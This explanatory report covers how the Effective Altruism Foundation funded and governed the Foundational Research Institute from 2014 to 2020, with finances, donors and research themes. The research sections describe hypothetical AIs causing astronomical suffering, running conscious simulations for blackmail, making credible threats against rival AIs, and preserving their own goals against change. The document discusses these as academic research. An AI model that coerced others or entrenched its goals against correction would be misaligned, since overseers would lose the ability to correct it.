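# How the Effective Altruism Foundation Funded the Foundational Research Institute, 2014–2020

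## What were the two organisations, and how were they connected?

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that studied how the long-term future, and advanced artificial intelligence in particular, might cause suffering on an enormous scale. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity in Basel with a sister association in Germany, ran FRI as one of its projects, after two older Swiss associations had paid for FRI's work in 2014 and 2015. FRI changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020 and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Most of the evidence about the arrangement comes from the organisations' own accounts, web pages and annual reviews.

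### The ideas

Both organisations came out of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement. EAF's co-founder Lucius Caviola, in *Effective altruism*, describes its central question as how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. Common answers are to fight global poverty, improve the lives of animals, or reduce the dangers of new technologies. EAF worked on all three at some point.

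FRI's research also rested on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. In *Our Mission*, a statement of FRI's aims, Lukas Gloor wrote that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression. FRI still valued happiness and people's life goals. It also cared about the suffering of animals, and of artificial minds if any came to exist.

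Anyone who holds both views has reason to care about how bad a long future could be, as well as whether there will be one. FRI called this danger an s-risk, short for suffering risk, meaning a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. In *S-risks*, a talk on behalf of FRI, Max Daniel (2017) described the scale slightly differently, as suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and measured significance against the suffering one should expect in the future.

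Gloor's example of an s-risk starts from factory farming. People's attitudes to animals have improved since the Middle Ages, yet people now harm far more animals, because veterinary medicine, nutrition science and agricultural chemistry made intensive farming efficient and market forces spread it. An s-risk from AI would be a similar outcome, which nobody would have to intend, but superhuman AI and space travel would multiply the scale.

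Gloor gave two reasons for concentrating on AI. A system much more intelligent than humans could invent other technologies by itself, including the means to colonise space quickly. It would also be far better than human societies at preserving its goals, so whoever influenced those goals early might affect the future for thousands or even millions of years.

### How FRI began

Brian Tomasik wrote about suffering for seven years before the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) existed. According to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a Timelines chronology that Issa Rice started, Tomasik put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006 and retitled it "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. He was still working at Microsoft on 11 July 2013, when he opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. FRI's web domain dates from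 30 August 2013, and Tomasik left Microsoft that October to focus on research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page gives July 2013 as FRI's founding date. FRI had no expenses that year because volunteers did all the work.

FRI had several founders. Tomasik calls himself a co-founder, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Jonas Vollmer, who later led EAF, as another. An older staff page from the Center lists Caviola as a co-founder of both FRI and EAF. EAF wrote in its list of projects, "We founded the Center on Long-term Risk in 2013". This cannot be literally true, since EAF did not yet exist, but it makes sense if "we" means the people who later set up EAF.

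### From two associations to a foundation

In 2014, the money for FRI's work came through two associations based in Basel. The larger was GBS Switzerland, the Swiss chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation. The foundation and its Swiss chapter had started a joint project on effective altruism, according to the foundation's *Effective Altruism* page. The second association was Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH).

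EACH and GBS Switzerland both paid for the same projects for tax reasons. On its transparency page, the Effective Altruism Foundation explains that EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little before GBS Switzerland did, so some large early donors gave to EACH. EACH therefore hired some of the employees. However, GBS Switzerland paid nearly all of the research costs in 2014 and almost nine-tenths in 2015.

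The division between GBS Switzerland and FRI is unclear. EAF says GBS Switzerland did the 2014 research "in collaboration with" FRI, and lists the blog *Crucial Considerations* as a GBS Switzerland project. Rice's chronology lists the blog as an FRI project.

EAF's charter dates from 24 July 2015. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation that November, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. EAF's table of expenses for 2015 has a separate column for each of the three bodies, and EAF's own column shows zero for FRI. Strictly speaking, EAF's predecessors funded FRI in 2014 and 2015, and EAF took over in 2016. In 2015 the associations may mainly have received money and spent it on FRI's behalf, since Tomasik reports that he raised the entire budget for that year and hired FRI's first full-time employee.

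The new body was a foundation under Article 80 of the Swiss Civil Code, with its seat in Basel and supervised by a federal authority in Bern. The purpose stated in its charter was to improve the quality of life of as many sentient beings as possible, using scientific methods. The charter also mentioned poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and "responsible approaches to future technologies", the last of which covered FRI's subject. The German Effective Altruism Foundation had the same name, *Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus*, but was legally an association in Berlin. The Swiss foundation went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024, and the German association was inactive by 2025.

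### What it meant to be a project of EAF

The terms used to describe the relationship changed over about two years. A 2015 post in the *Working At EA Organizations series* advertised a research job at FRI as one of three vacancies at EAF, and described FRI as EAF's "sister-organization". Applicants were to contact Tomasik or Gloor. The Foundational Research Institute's *Wild animal suffering research plans 2016* (2016) called EAF the "umbrella organisation" and asked donors who wanted to support FRI to make a bank transfer to EAF with "FRI" as the payment purpose.

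The clearest statement of the connection is in the *Annual Financial Statement 2016* that EAF drew up for FRI. It describes FRI as "a project of" EAF and also "a recognized club in Switzerland", with finances managed entirely by EAF. "Club" is presumably a translation of *Verein*, the ordinary Swiss form of association, which GBS Switzerland and EACH had also used. So FRI seems to have had a legal existence of its own, at least on paper. But the charter, seat, board and auditor in those accounts are all EAF's, and there is no sign of a separate FRI board. EAF's expense tables for 2015 also suggest that FRI was part of EAF. They list FRI alongside EAF's other projects and put grants to outside charities in a separate row.

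The two organisations also shared staff and premises. EAF opened a headquarters in Berlin in 2016, and its team grew that year from 13 to more than 25 full-time equivalents, according to its *Our plans for 2017*. FRI's staff worked at the Berlin headquarters or remotely. Mike Johnson, an outside critic, introduced FRI as a "Berlin-based group" with Max Daniel as its executive director in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017). EAF's plans for 2018 described a single operations team that supported all of its projects. FRI was to have five to nine full-time equivalents that year, out of 11 to 16 across EAF's three main projects, which made it the largest of the three.

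The overlap extended to the board. Eight people sat on EAF's board in June 2017, and at least four of them worked for FRI:

- Lukas Gloor, the board's president from 2015, wrote FRI's mission statement and published ethical research for it.
- Max Daniel, who joined the board in 2017, was FRI's executive director that summer.
- Caspar Oesterheld also joined in 2017, and was an FRI researcher from 2016 until 2018.
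- Tobias Baumann, another arrival of 2017, appears among FRI's researchers in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*.

A fifth member, David Althaus, had been on the board since 2016. In September of that year, FRI published a paper on s-risks that he wrote with Gloor. The others were the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, Ruairí Donnelly, and Vollmer, who was vice-president. All eight terms were due to end in 2019.

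Board members were not paid as trustees, but the Effective Altruism Foundation could employ them in a separate post, according to its *ANBI Information*, a page for Dutch donors. The board also helped decide where the money went. EAF divided its unrestricted donations of 2016 (gifts it could spend on any project) partly by donors' preferences and partly by the board's judgment of which projects were most effective and could use more funding. Gloor presided over that board while doing research for one of the projects. EAF acknowledged on its transparency page that conflicts of interest on the board had downsides, but wrote that the members' commitment and understanding of the mission outweighed them. This is not evidence that the board favoured FRI unfairly, but it does mean that FRI was never an outside applicant asking EAF for a grant.

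### EAF's other projects

FRI competed for attention and money with a varied set of neighbours, most of which EAF had given up by the end of 2019:

- Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which began in 2014, raised money for charities from professional poker players. EAF kept it, but decided at the end of 2018 not to make its expansion a priority.
- Sentience Politics campaigned for animals, chiefly through Swiss ballot initiatives, and did research on animal advocacy. EAF launched it in 2014, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, although EAF's later project list has 2013. It became independent in 2017. Two of its staff took the research side into a new organisation, the Sentience Institute, with a seed grant from EAF.
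- Research on the suffering of wild animals was part of Sentience Politics until June 2017, when EAF made it a separate project that lived on earmarked gifts alone. In January 2019 it merged with another group, Utility Farm, to form the independent Wild Animal Initiative.
- Community building meant conferences, local groups, career advice and media work for effective altruists in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. EAF did this from 2012 (through its predecessors at first) until 2018, and then passed it to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups.
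- Tax-deductible regranting let donors in countries such as Germany and Switzerland support foreign charities through EAF and still claim the deduction. EAF was looking for a successor to take this over at the end of 2019, and the service ran until late 2021.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) dated the community-building handover to 2018, but EAF's plans for 2019, written near the end of 2018, describe a transfer still in progress. In its plans for 2020, EAF admitted that it could have done more to smooth the transition in Germany and said it had put extra resources into the problem in the second half of 2019.

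EAF had reasons besides s-risks for shedding these projects. In the *Annual Review 2017*, it argued that Swiss political campaigning would be more likely to succeed apart from the research division, which was its explanation for the Sentience Politics split. It had also concluded that it had grown too fast in some areas without enough long-term planning. It stopped describing itself as a think tank and became a "project incubator" that would launch and run projects. EAF said in its new vision statement that it would pay "special attention" to s-risks, but its work that year still covered poverty, animals and the German-speaking community.

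By the end of 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had adopted FRI's purpose as its own. In its plans for 2019, EAF described its work as research on how best to reduce suffering, with a current focus on the worst s-risks from advanced AI, and said it was handing over community building to concentrate on its core priorities. Donors could no longer earmark gifts for FRI, although EAF said it might make exceptions for large donations. From 2018 onwards, FRI had no separate accounts, and its finances were part of what CLR's transparency page calls "EAF core".

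## How much money did FRI have, and where did it come from?

FRI spent less than $30,000 in 2014 and about CHF 245,000 in 2016, when a Swiss franc was worth roughly a US dollar. According to EAF's accounts, private donors provided the money, and most of the 2016 income came from gifts they had not earmarked for FRI. The last separate figures for FRI are in a provisional budget for 2018. The sums for 2019 and 2020 cover all of EAF's work, so the jump after 2018 does not mean that FRI tripled in size.

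| Year | Amount | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | FRI's expenses |
| 2014 | $28,422 | FRI's expenses |
| 2015 | CHF 72,261 | FRI's expenses |
| 2016 | CHF 245,154 | FRI's operating expenses |
| 2017 | No figure in EAF's annual review | – |
| 2018 | CHF 318,188 | Provisional budget for FRI |
| 2019 | $925,000 | Budget for all of EAF (12 full-time equivalents) |
| 2020 | $994,000 | Budget for all of EAF (7.4 full-time equivalents) |

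The first two figures come from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives a slightly different figure for 2014, CHF 29,204 for "Research", which was somewhat more than $28,422 at the exchange rates of the time. That category also included the blog *Crucial Considerations*, which may explain the difference.

In 2015 FRI accounted for 6.5% of what EAF and its two predecessors spent. This share was low partly because 65% of the spending was grants to outside charities. FRI accounted for 18% of the CHF 391,271 spent on the group's own projects. That was the smallest share of the four projects, just behind the 19% for Raising for Effective Giving (REG), the poker fundraising project.

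The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) gave no spending figure for FRI in its annual review for 2017. In the review, EAF admitted that it had overestimated its own funds in July and planned too optimistically, a mistake it corrected in August. It blamed the complexity of its accounts, which involved four currencies, tax exemption in five countries and large payments to other organisations.

EAF's provisional budget for 2018 allocated a third of its planned spending to FRI, for five to nine full-time equivalents. That was at most about CHF 64,000 per full-time equivalent, including all non-salary costs.

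### What FRI spent in 2016

Only 2016 has detailed accounts. The Effective Altruism Foundation prepared a separate statement for FRI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists on its transparency page. FRI's costs more than tripled from 2015 to 2016.

| Cost in 2016 | CHF | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 105,020 | 43% |
| Contractors | 33,002 | 13% |
| Travel | 31,800 | 13% |
| Accommodation | 23,875 | 10% |
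| Social insurance | 16,156 | 7% |
| Everything else | 35,301 | 14% |
| Total | 245,154 | 100% |

Travel and accommodation together cost more than half as much as payroll. This may be partly because some of FRI's staff worked remotely, but the accounts do not break these items down further. FRI made no grants.

The payroll figure is low for a research group, perhaps partly because of EAF's pay policy. EAF wrote on its page for Dutch donors that pay should match similar jobs at similar organisations, allow staff "to make a living", and not differ greatly between colleagues. The accounts may also leave out some of FRI's costs. They list only CHF 5,760 for its rent and CHF 324 for its auditing, and they do not show whether FRI paid part of the salaries of the EAF staff who managed its finances.

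### Where the 2016 income came from

EAF received CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations in 2016 and CHF 372,375 in restricted ones. The Effective Altruism Foundation divided the money among its four projects as follows, in francs:

| Project | Unrestricted gifts | Restricted gifts | Other income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 | 52,394 | 75,563 | 566,579 |
| Outreach | 279,592 | 50,672 | 49,906 | 380,170 |
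| Sentience Politics | 90,630 | 134,687 | 31,560 | 256,877 |
| REG | 69,073 | 134,621 | 31,244 | 234,938 |

FRI got half of the unrestricted money but only 14% of the restricted money, so more than three-quarters of its income depended on how EAF chose to divide the unrestricted money. Sentience Politics and REG, by contrast, got over half of their income from donations made specifically for them.

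The total for FRI exactly matches FRI's own statement, which lists CHF 565,148 in donations, CHF 1,430 in extraordinary income and CHF 1 in interest. EAF produced both documents, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic, but EAF did have an outside auditor, Hägi Treuhand in Basel.

The two documents classify the money differently. FRI's statement lists zero "externally restricted donations", while EAF's page shows CHF 52,394 in restricted gifts for FRI. Since the totals match, FRI's statement must include these gifts, presumably under ordinary donations. An accountant could reasonably treat a gift earmarked for FRI as restricted in EAF's books but unrestricted in FRI's, because FRI could spend it on any of its work.

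EAF describes the "other income" as coming from other sources, "including differences in exchange rates". But for the totals to agree, nearly all of it, about CHF 74,000, must appear as donations in FRI's statement. Neither document identifies the source of this money.

FRI ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703, more than it had spent in all of 2016. The surplus was money EAF had assigned to FRI that FRI had not yet used, and FRI could not have taken it elsewhere.

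### How the board chose

EAF does not explain how it used its criteria to set each share of the unrestricted gifts. Of these criteria, room for more funding fits the accounts least well. After its restricted gifts and other income, FRI needed about CHF 123,000 in unrestricted money to cover its 2016 costs, but it received more than three and a half times that. Charities receive many of their gifts in December, so some of this money may have been meant for 2017. The board may also have wanted FRI to hire. Some reserve was normal too. In its plans for 2018, EAF wanted to hold 18 months of expenses and pointed out that many effective altruist organisations held 24.

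At the end of 2017, FRI still had the longer-lasting reserves, with CHF 417,281, enough for 16 months, compared with 11 months each for the community and philanthropy projects. EAF put FRI's remaining funding gap at CHF 60,000, about the amount needed to extend its reserves to 18 months. The gaps for the other two projects were more than twice as large.

At least half of the board members in June 2017 worked for FRI, but three of them had joined the board only that year and may not have helped divide the 2016 money.

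People who believe s-risks are the most important problem will want to work on them and will tend to think a project studying them deserves the most money. They could sincerely believe this without considering their own jobs. But for a donor who did not already share the belief, the size of FRI's allotment was weak evidence that FRI was the best of the four projects, because some of the people judging it had already chosen to work on it.

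EAF's current conflict-of-interest policy makes the board responsible for identifying, disclosing and managing conflicts. It covers personal interests, including those of family and friends, and duties to other organisations. A board member who drew a salary from FRI's budget would have had a personal interest in the size of that budget. It is less clear whether an unpaid researcher on the board would have had a conflict, since FRI was part of EAF and the policy's example of a competing duty is one owed to another charity. The policy has no rule about abstaining from votes, and its register lists no current conflicts. Because this version is recent, it doesn't show which rules the board followed in 2016.

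Donors may have had more say over unrestricted gifts than the term suggests. A large donor could tell EAF that they cared most about FRI without formally restricting the gift, and EAF took such preferences into account. If EAF's largest donors did this, they may have had more influence than the board over FRI's half of the money. EAF's figures do not separate the two influences.

### What an earmark could do

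Donors who earmarked a gift for FRI could not be sure that it would increase FRI's total funding. If someone had given an extra CHF 50,000 for FRI in 2016, the board could have moved CHF 50,000 of FRI's unrestricted money to outreach. The gift would have gone to FRI as promised, but FRI's total would have stayed the same. The board could have offset earmarked gifts in this way up to CHF 438,622, the full amount of unrestricted money it allotted to FRI. For REG, which received less unrestricted money, the limit was only CHF 69,073.

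In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledged that earmarking "may not always make a counterfactual difference", because everyone worked in the same office and discussed strategy together, although EAF thought that it often would. Earmarking was most likely to matter for work that EAF would cut first if money ran short, such as processing tax-deductible donations. FRI was not in that group, and EAF expected to spend most of its non-earmarked donations on FRI, community building and new ideas.

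When EAF ended earmarking in late 2018, FRI probably lost little, since restricted gifts had made up only 9% of its income in 2016. The change mattered more to donors who wanted to fund only FRI's research, because their money now also supported REG and a Zurich ballot initiative on development aid.

### The donors

FRI's 2016 statement has one sentence on where the money came from: "EAF is financed by donations from private donors." The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote on its undated page for Dutch donors that most of its funding came from individuals who had pledged a percentage of their income to effective charities, and that no institution contributed a significant amount.

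In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that it relied on "a very small number of donors" for 80% of its funding. It did not name these donors in the plans or say how many there were. This reliance is compatible with the pledges, even though they might suggest a broad base of modest donors, because wealthy people sign giving pledges too. The 80% applies to EAF as a whole, so the figure for FRI alone could have been higher or lower.

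EAF tried to reduce this dependence in 2018, with limited success. It had promising first conversations with several major philanthropists, but most led to nothing. When a reader asked what it had learned, EAF said it should have set out a plan with regular check-ins from the beginning, and talked less about effective altruism and more about the philanthropists' own problems. The first large institutional gift came in 2019, when the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $1 million.

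One earlier institutional grant probably paid for work by an FRI researcher without being part of FRI's income. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, recommended $20,000 for Kaj Sotala to study whether AI systems could learn concepts the way humans do. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, a profile on the institute's website, lists Sotala as a researcher at FRI. But the grant's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), gives his institution as Theiss Research, an American non-profit, and FRI's accounts for 2016 do not mention the grant. Most likely Theiss Research handled the money, and Kumar named FRI because Sotala was working there when the profile appeared.

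### Money for other charities

EAF also raised several million dollars a year for other organisations, separate from its own budget. It reported raising $5,160,435 from professional poker players in 2018, about sixteen times FRI's provisional budget for that year. The total counts only donations that EAF believed the players would not otherwise have made to effective charities. About 34% went to charities concerned with the long-term future.

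The tax-deduction service passed on another $2,494,210. EAF claimed much less credit for this money, because most of the donors would have given anyway. It estimated that the service led to $400,000 in additional donations, and that the net benefit was only $57,851 after subtracting expenses and the value of staff time it could have used for something else. The $2,494,210 may overlap with the poker total, since poker players could also have used the tax service.

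In 2017, EAF advised major donors whom it expected to give between $10 million and $20 million to effective charities the following year. It left these gifts out of its totals because it thought there was more than a 75% chance that most of them would have happened without its advice.

### Reserves and office costs

By late 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was no longer short of money. It had $1.4 million in reserve, enough for 18 months, and wanted another $400,000 to reach 24. It told donors who were undecided between causes that its improved finances were "a reason to donate elsewhere this year". If its reserves rose above 24 months, it would consider moving the surplus to the EAF Fund, its pool for outside grants. A large reserve made sense because EAF had so few major donors, and losing even one could cause a budget shortfall that would take time to cover.

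A year later the reserves had fallen slightly, to $1,305,000, or 15 months of expenses, excluding $600,000 in the EAF Fund. EAF asked for $185,000 to get back to 18 months, and set a second target of 24 months.

Part of the reserve was in the global stock market. The Effective Altruism Foundation's investment policy is to keep 9 to 12 months of expenses in cash and invest the rest, aiming for a long-term return of 5% a year. The reasoning is that a charity can tolerate larger swings in value than an ordinary investor, provided it can still pay its bills. On the 2020 budget, the policy would have left between about $310,000 and $560,000 to invest.

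EAF's budgeted cost per full-time equivalent rose by roughly three-quarters, from about $77,000 for 2019 to about $134,000 for 2020. EAF said this was because it had lost access to free office space and because living in London cost much more than living in Berlin. The free space was presumably at Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation whose Berlin premises EAF had moved into in 2018. If so, Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft had in effect been making a donation that did not appear in EAF's budget.

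Some of the increase may also have come from spreading fixed costs over fewer people. EAF had planned for 12 full-time equivalents in 2019, but one candidate turned down a job offer and another left within a few months. An audit or a research workshop costs about the same whether an organisation has seven employees or twelve.

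## What research did the money pay for?

FRI's researchers began with general arguments for taking s-risks seriously. By 2019 they were mostly working on the narrower problem of keeping powerful AI systems from threatening and fighting each other. EAF's accounts do not divide the costs by paper, but FRI's publications and EAF's grants to outside researchers show roughly what donors paid for.

### The case for working on s-risks

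David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the basic case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Most people concerned with the long-term future were trying to prevent human extinction. Althaus and Gloor compared this to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few are utopias, others are good but contain serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but often does little to improve them.

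Whether more tickets are worth having depends on how much happiness one expects for each unit of suffering and how much one thinks it takes to make up for it. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, but thinks it takes 1,000 to make up for it, should work on improving the tickets.

Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated that the future would contain a million times more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor agreed that there would probably be more happiness, but thought such an extreme ratio was overconfident. They argued that people tend to be optimistic despite precedents like factory farming, and that an AI indifferent to suffering could cause it in many ways, only one of which has to happen.

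How much this last point adds depends on numbers that Althaus and Gloor did not give. Ten independent possibilities with a 1% chance each give an almost 10% chance that at least one will happen. If each has a one in a million chance, the combined chance is only about one in 100,000. Althaus and Gloor conceded in a footnote that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident, but they still expected the bad accidents to matter more, at least to anyone who gives some extra weight to suffering.

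Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, made a more detailed case in the journal *Informatica*. They described three ways in which an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause an s-risk:

- It might build worker robots or programs that feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control their behaviour.
- It might run simulations of people or animals, for research or blackmail, that were detailed enough to be conscious.
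- It might get human values almost right, with one terrible flaw. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, and an AI that learned its values from history could give too much weight to beliefs like that.

The same AI could prevent suffering, for instance by stopping competition that forces everyone to give up their values or lose. Sotala and Gloor therefore supported ordinary work on aligning AI with human values. They also wanted research on fallback goals, simpler aims that an AI would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety checks. "Reduce suffering" might be a dangerous fallback, because rival AIs could then create suffering to force concessions.

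Sotala and Gloor claimed that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability. They supported the claim about probability with plausible scenarios and historical parallels, not estimates. They also discussed Carl Shulman's counterargument that future civilisations might deliberately produce enormous amounts of pleasure, in which case even a slight preference for pleasure over pain could leave more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accepted that this might make a mostly miserable future unlikely, but replied that the same technology would let someone mass-produce suffering for extortion.

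### Cooperation without contact

The most speculative of these papers, Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (August 2017), argued that we should take into account the values of beings too far away for us to ever see or contact.

The argument starts with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, while defecting gives the player $5. If everyone defects, each player gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38. But whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

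Oesterheld thought that players who reason in similar ways should cooperate, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Cooperating costs a player $5, and every additional cooperator is worth $2 to them. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it is evidence for more than 2.5 extra cooperators, which means it must raise the player's estimate of the chance that each of the others will cooperate by about 13 percentage points. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one that would be the best news about the world, but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice has no effect on the others.

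Oesterheld then applied the game to the universe, which is probably large enough to contain many beings who reason as we do but have other values. For example, someone who cares only about suffering might live where little of it remains. They could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by their own values, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 by the values of others. If they create the society, distant beings who face the opposite choice, such as art lovers, are more likely to reduce suffering. In practice, Oesterheld recommended promoting cooperation and moral pluralism, and making sure that future AIs reason correctly about such decisions.

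For FRI, Oesterheld's argument was a reason for people focused on suffering to help those with other goals. Althaus and Gloor had recommended the same thing for more ordinary reasons, such as the benefits of working together. Those reasons are easier to accept than Oesterheld's argument, which requires a disputed decision theory, a correlation with distant strangers that nobody can measure, and some idea of what the strangers value. He himself called the argument "an extraordinary claim" and focused more on how to research the open questions than on settling them.

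### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld also came up with surrogate goals, the idea behind FRI's most lasting line of technical work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, he proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. The post, which FRI published on its own blog in February 2018, was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize.

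A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an AI adopts so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants money from the AI would then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill people.

Suppose someone threatens an AI with a loss of 100 unless it pays 10. The AI should pay if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener will go through with it. Otherwise it should refuse, but sometimes it will misjudge the threatener. Say that the AI faces ten threats, pays nine times, and wrongly refuses once:

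| | Nine payments | One threat carried out | Total loss to the AI's makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a surrogate goal | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| With a surrogate goal | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The AI makes the same decisions in both cases, because it now counts the sphere as a loss of 100. But its makers do not care about platinum spheres, so they lose nothing when someone carries out the threat. They still lose the 90 in payments. A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, and it would not reduce their losses if the AI always paid.

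For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

- The threatener must believe that the AI really cares about the sphere. If they suspect a trick, they will threaten the original goal, and the makers will be no better off than before.
- The AI should respond to threats against the sphere just as it would have responded to the original threats.
- The new goal must not get in the way of the AI's normal work. Spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur naturally. The AI could also care only about spheres that someone makes as a threat, but then it would have to tell threats apart from ordinary bargaining.
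- The threatener should have no reason to threaten both goals at once. Baumann suggested that the AI should dislike larger spheres more, so that someone who wants to raise the stakes will make a bigger sphere.
- Threatening the AI must stay about as attractive as before. In the example, each threat costs the makers 9 on average instead of 19, so if the number of threats slightly more than doubled, the benefit would disappear. If threats became less attractive, threateners might punish the AI for adopting the goal.
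- The AI must keep the goal, even though it would have a reason to drop it or protect it with yet another surrogate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that this defeated the idea, while Baumann thought that an AI might be able to commit itself to making no further changes.

Keeping threats equally attractive is hard because the cost of making a sphere could change with the price of platinum or with mining technology. Baumann added in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will often not know exactly how attractive each threat is. With many AIs, it is also unclear whether those with similar goals should share a surrogate.

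### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2021 Oesterheld published a formal, more general version of the idea, called "safe Pareto improvements". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if one can be sure of this without predicting how the parties will behave.

Such predictions are difficult because many games have several reasonable outcomes. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two people should play Chicken, in which each tries to make the other give way, or receive $5 each. The paper is about cases where one can compare two games without knowing how people would play them, by matching each outcome of the old game with an outcome of the new one. In the surrogate-goal example, "the AI pays" matches "the AI pays", and "the threat is carried out" matches the same event with a harmless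 target. The makers do better in the new game if the threat is carried out, and the threatener does equally well in either game, provided that making the sphere costs no more than the original threat.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) defines game G′ as a safe Pareto improvement on game G if there is a matching between their outcomes in which no player ever does worse in G′ and at least one possible outcome is strictly better. The proof assumes that players will treat two games with the same structure in the same way. This assumption is a formal counterpart of Baumann's condition that the AI should respond to both kinds of threat alike. The mathematics makes that condition precise but does not show how to build an AI that meets it.

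*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to players who act through computer programs. A change to the programs is a safe Pareto improvement if every player does at least as well with it as without it, whatever programs they would otherwise have used. One such change is to have the programs renegotiate whenever they would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome.

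### The research agenda

EAF had planned to publish a research agenda in 2019, and Jesse Clifton, a statistics PhD student whom it hired part-time that year, wrote most of it. The agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), is about how advanced AI systems, or people using them, could avoid wars, coercion and other costly failures to cooperate. "Transformative" AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

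Clifton drew on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war, and used an example from Robert Powell to show that one of them, indivisible territory, does not explain war alone. In the example, two countries want the same territory, which is worth 100 to each and cannot be divided. One country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they instead let a war simulator that they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, the values rise to 60 and 40, so rational countries should prefer the simulator.

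That left two main explanations: the sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or they have private information and reasons to lie about it. AI could change both. If AI systems could inspect each other's code, they might find it easier to make believable promises. But they might also make believable threats, and rush to do so before their rivals do, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

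The agenda covered AI governance, credible commitments, peaceful bargaining (including surrogate goals), machine learning, human overseers and the foundations of decision theory. It gave outside researchers problems they could work on without accepting FRI's moral views, since a war between AI systems would be bad by almost anyone's values.

### The workshops

EAF held three research workshops on s-risks in 2019. The first, for junior researchers, ran for two days in Berlin in March. The second ran for two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, and twenty-one AI safety and strategy researchers attended, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI. The third ran for three days near London in November and included both junior and more experienced people.

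The Effective Altruism Foundation reported that workshop participants in California rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings may be too favourable, because people who travel to a workshop tend to be interested in its subject already and the organiser ran the survey. Their attendance is probably better evidence than their ratings that researchers at leading labs took FRI's questions seriously.

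### The EAF Fund

EAF also paid for research outside FRI. In November 2018, EAF's *Launching the EAF Fund* announced a separate pool of donations, with a balance of $68,638. Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer managed the fund and decided on grants by majority vote. They expected to have $400,000 to $1.5 million to give away in the first year.

One reader objected to the fund's aim of preventing "worst-case risks (s-risks)". By FRI's definition at the time, a future with 10^35 happy people and 10^25 unhappy ones was an s-risk, even though happy people would outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. The reader thought such a future would be an amazing outcome. EAF agreed to change the wording. Another reader wanted a name that made the focus on suffering clear, but EAF thought "S-risk Fund" would make it harder to raise money from people such as poker players.

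The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists the fund's first eight grants:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rethink Priorities | $26,000 | Surveys on population ethics and wild-animal suffering |
| 2018 | Daniel Kokotajlo | $27,450 | A year without teaching, to study cooperation between AIs that have no contact |
| 2019 | Arif Ahmed | $81,503 | A year without teaching at Cambridge, to study evidential decision theory |
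| 2019 | Tobias Pulver | $63,456 | A master's degree, to move into AI governance |
| 2019 | Wild Animal Initiative | $39,200 | Research on wild-animal welfare in the long term |
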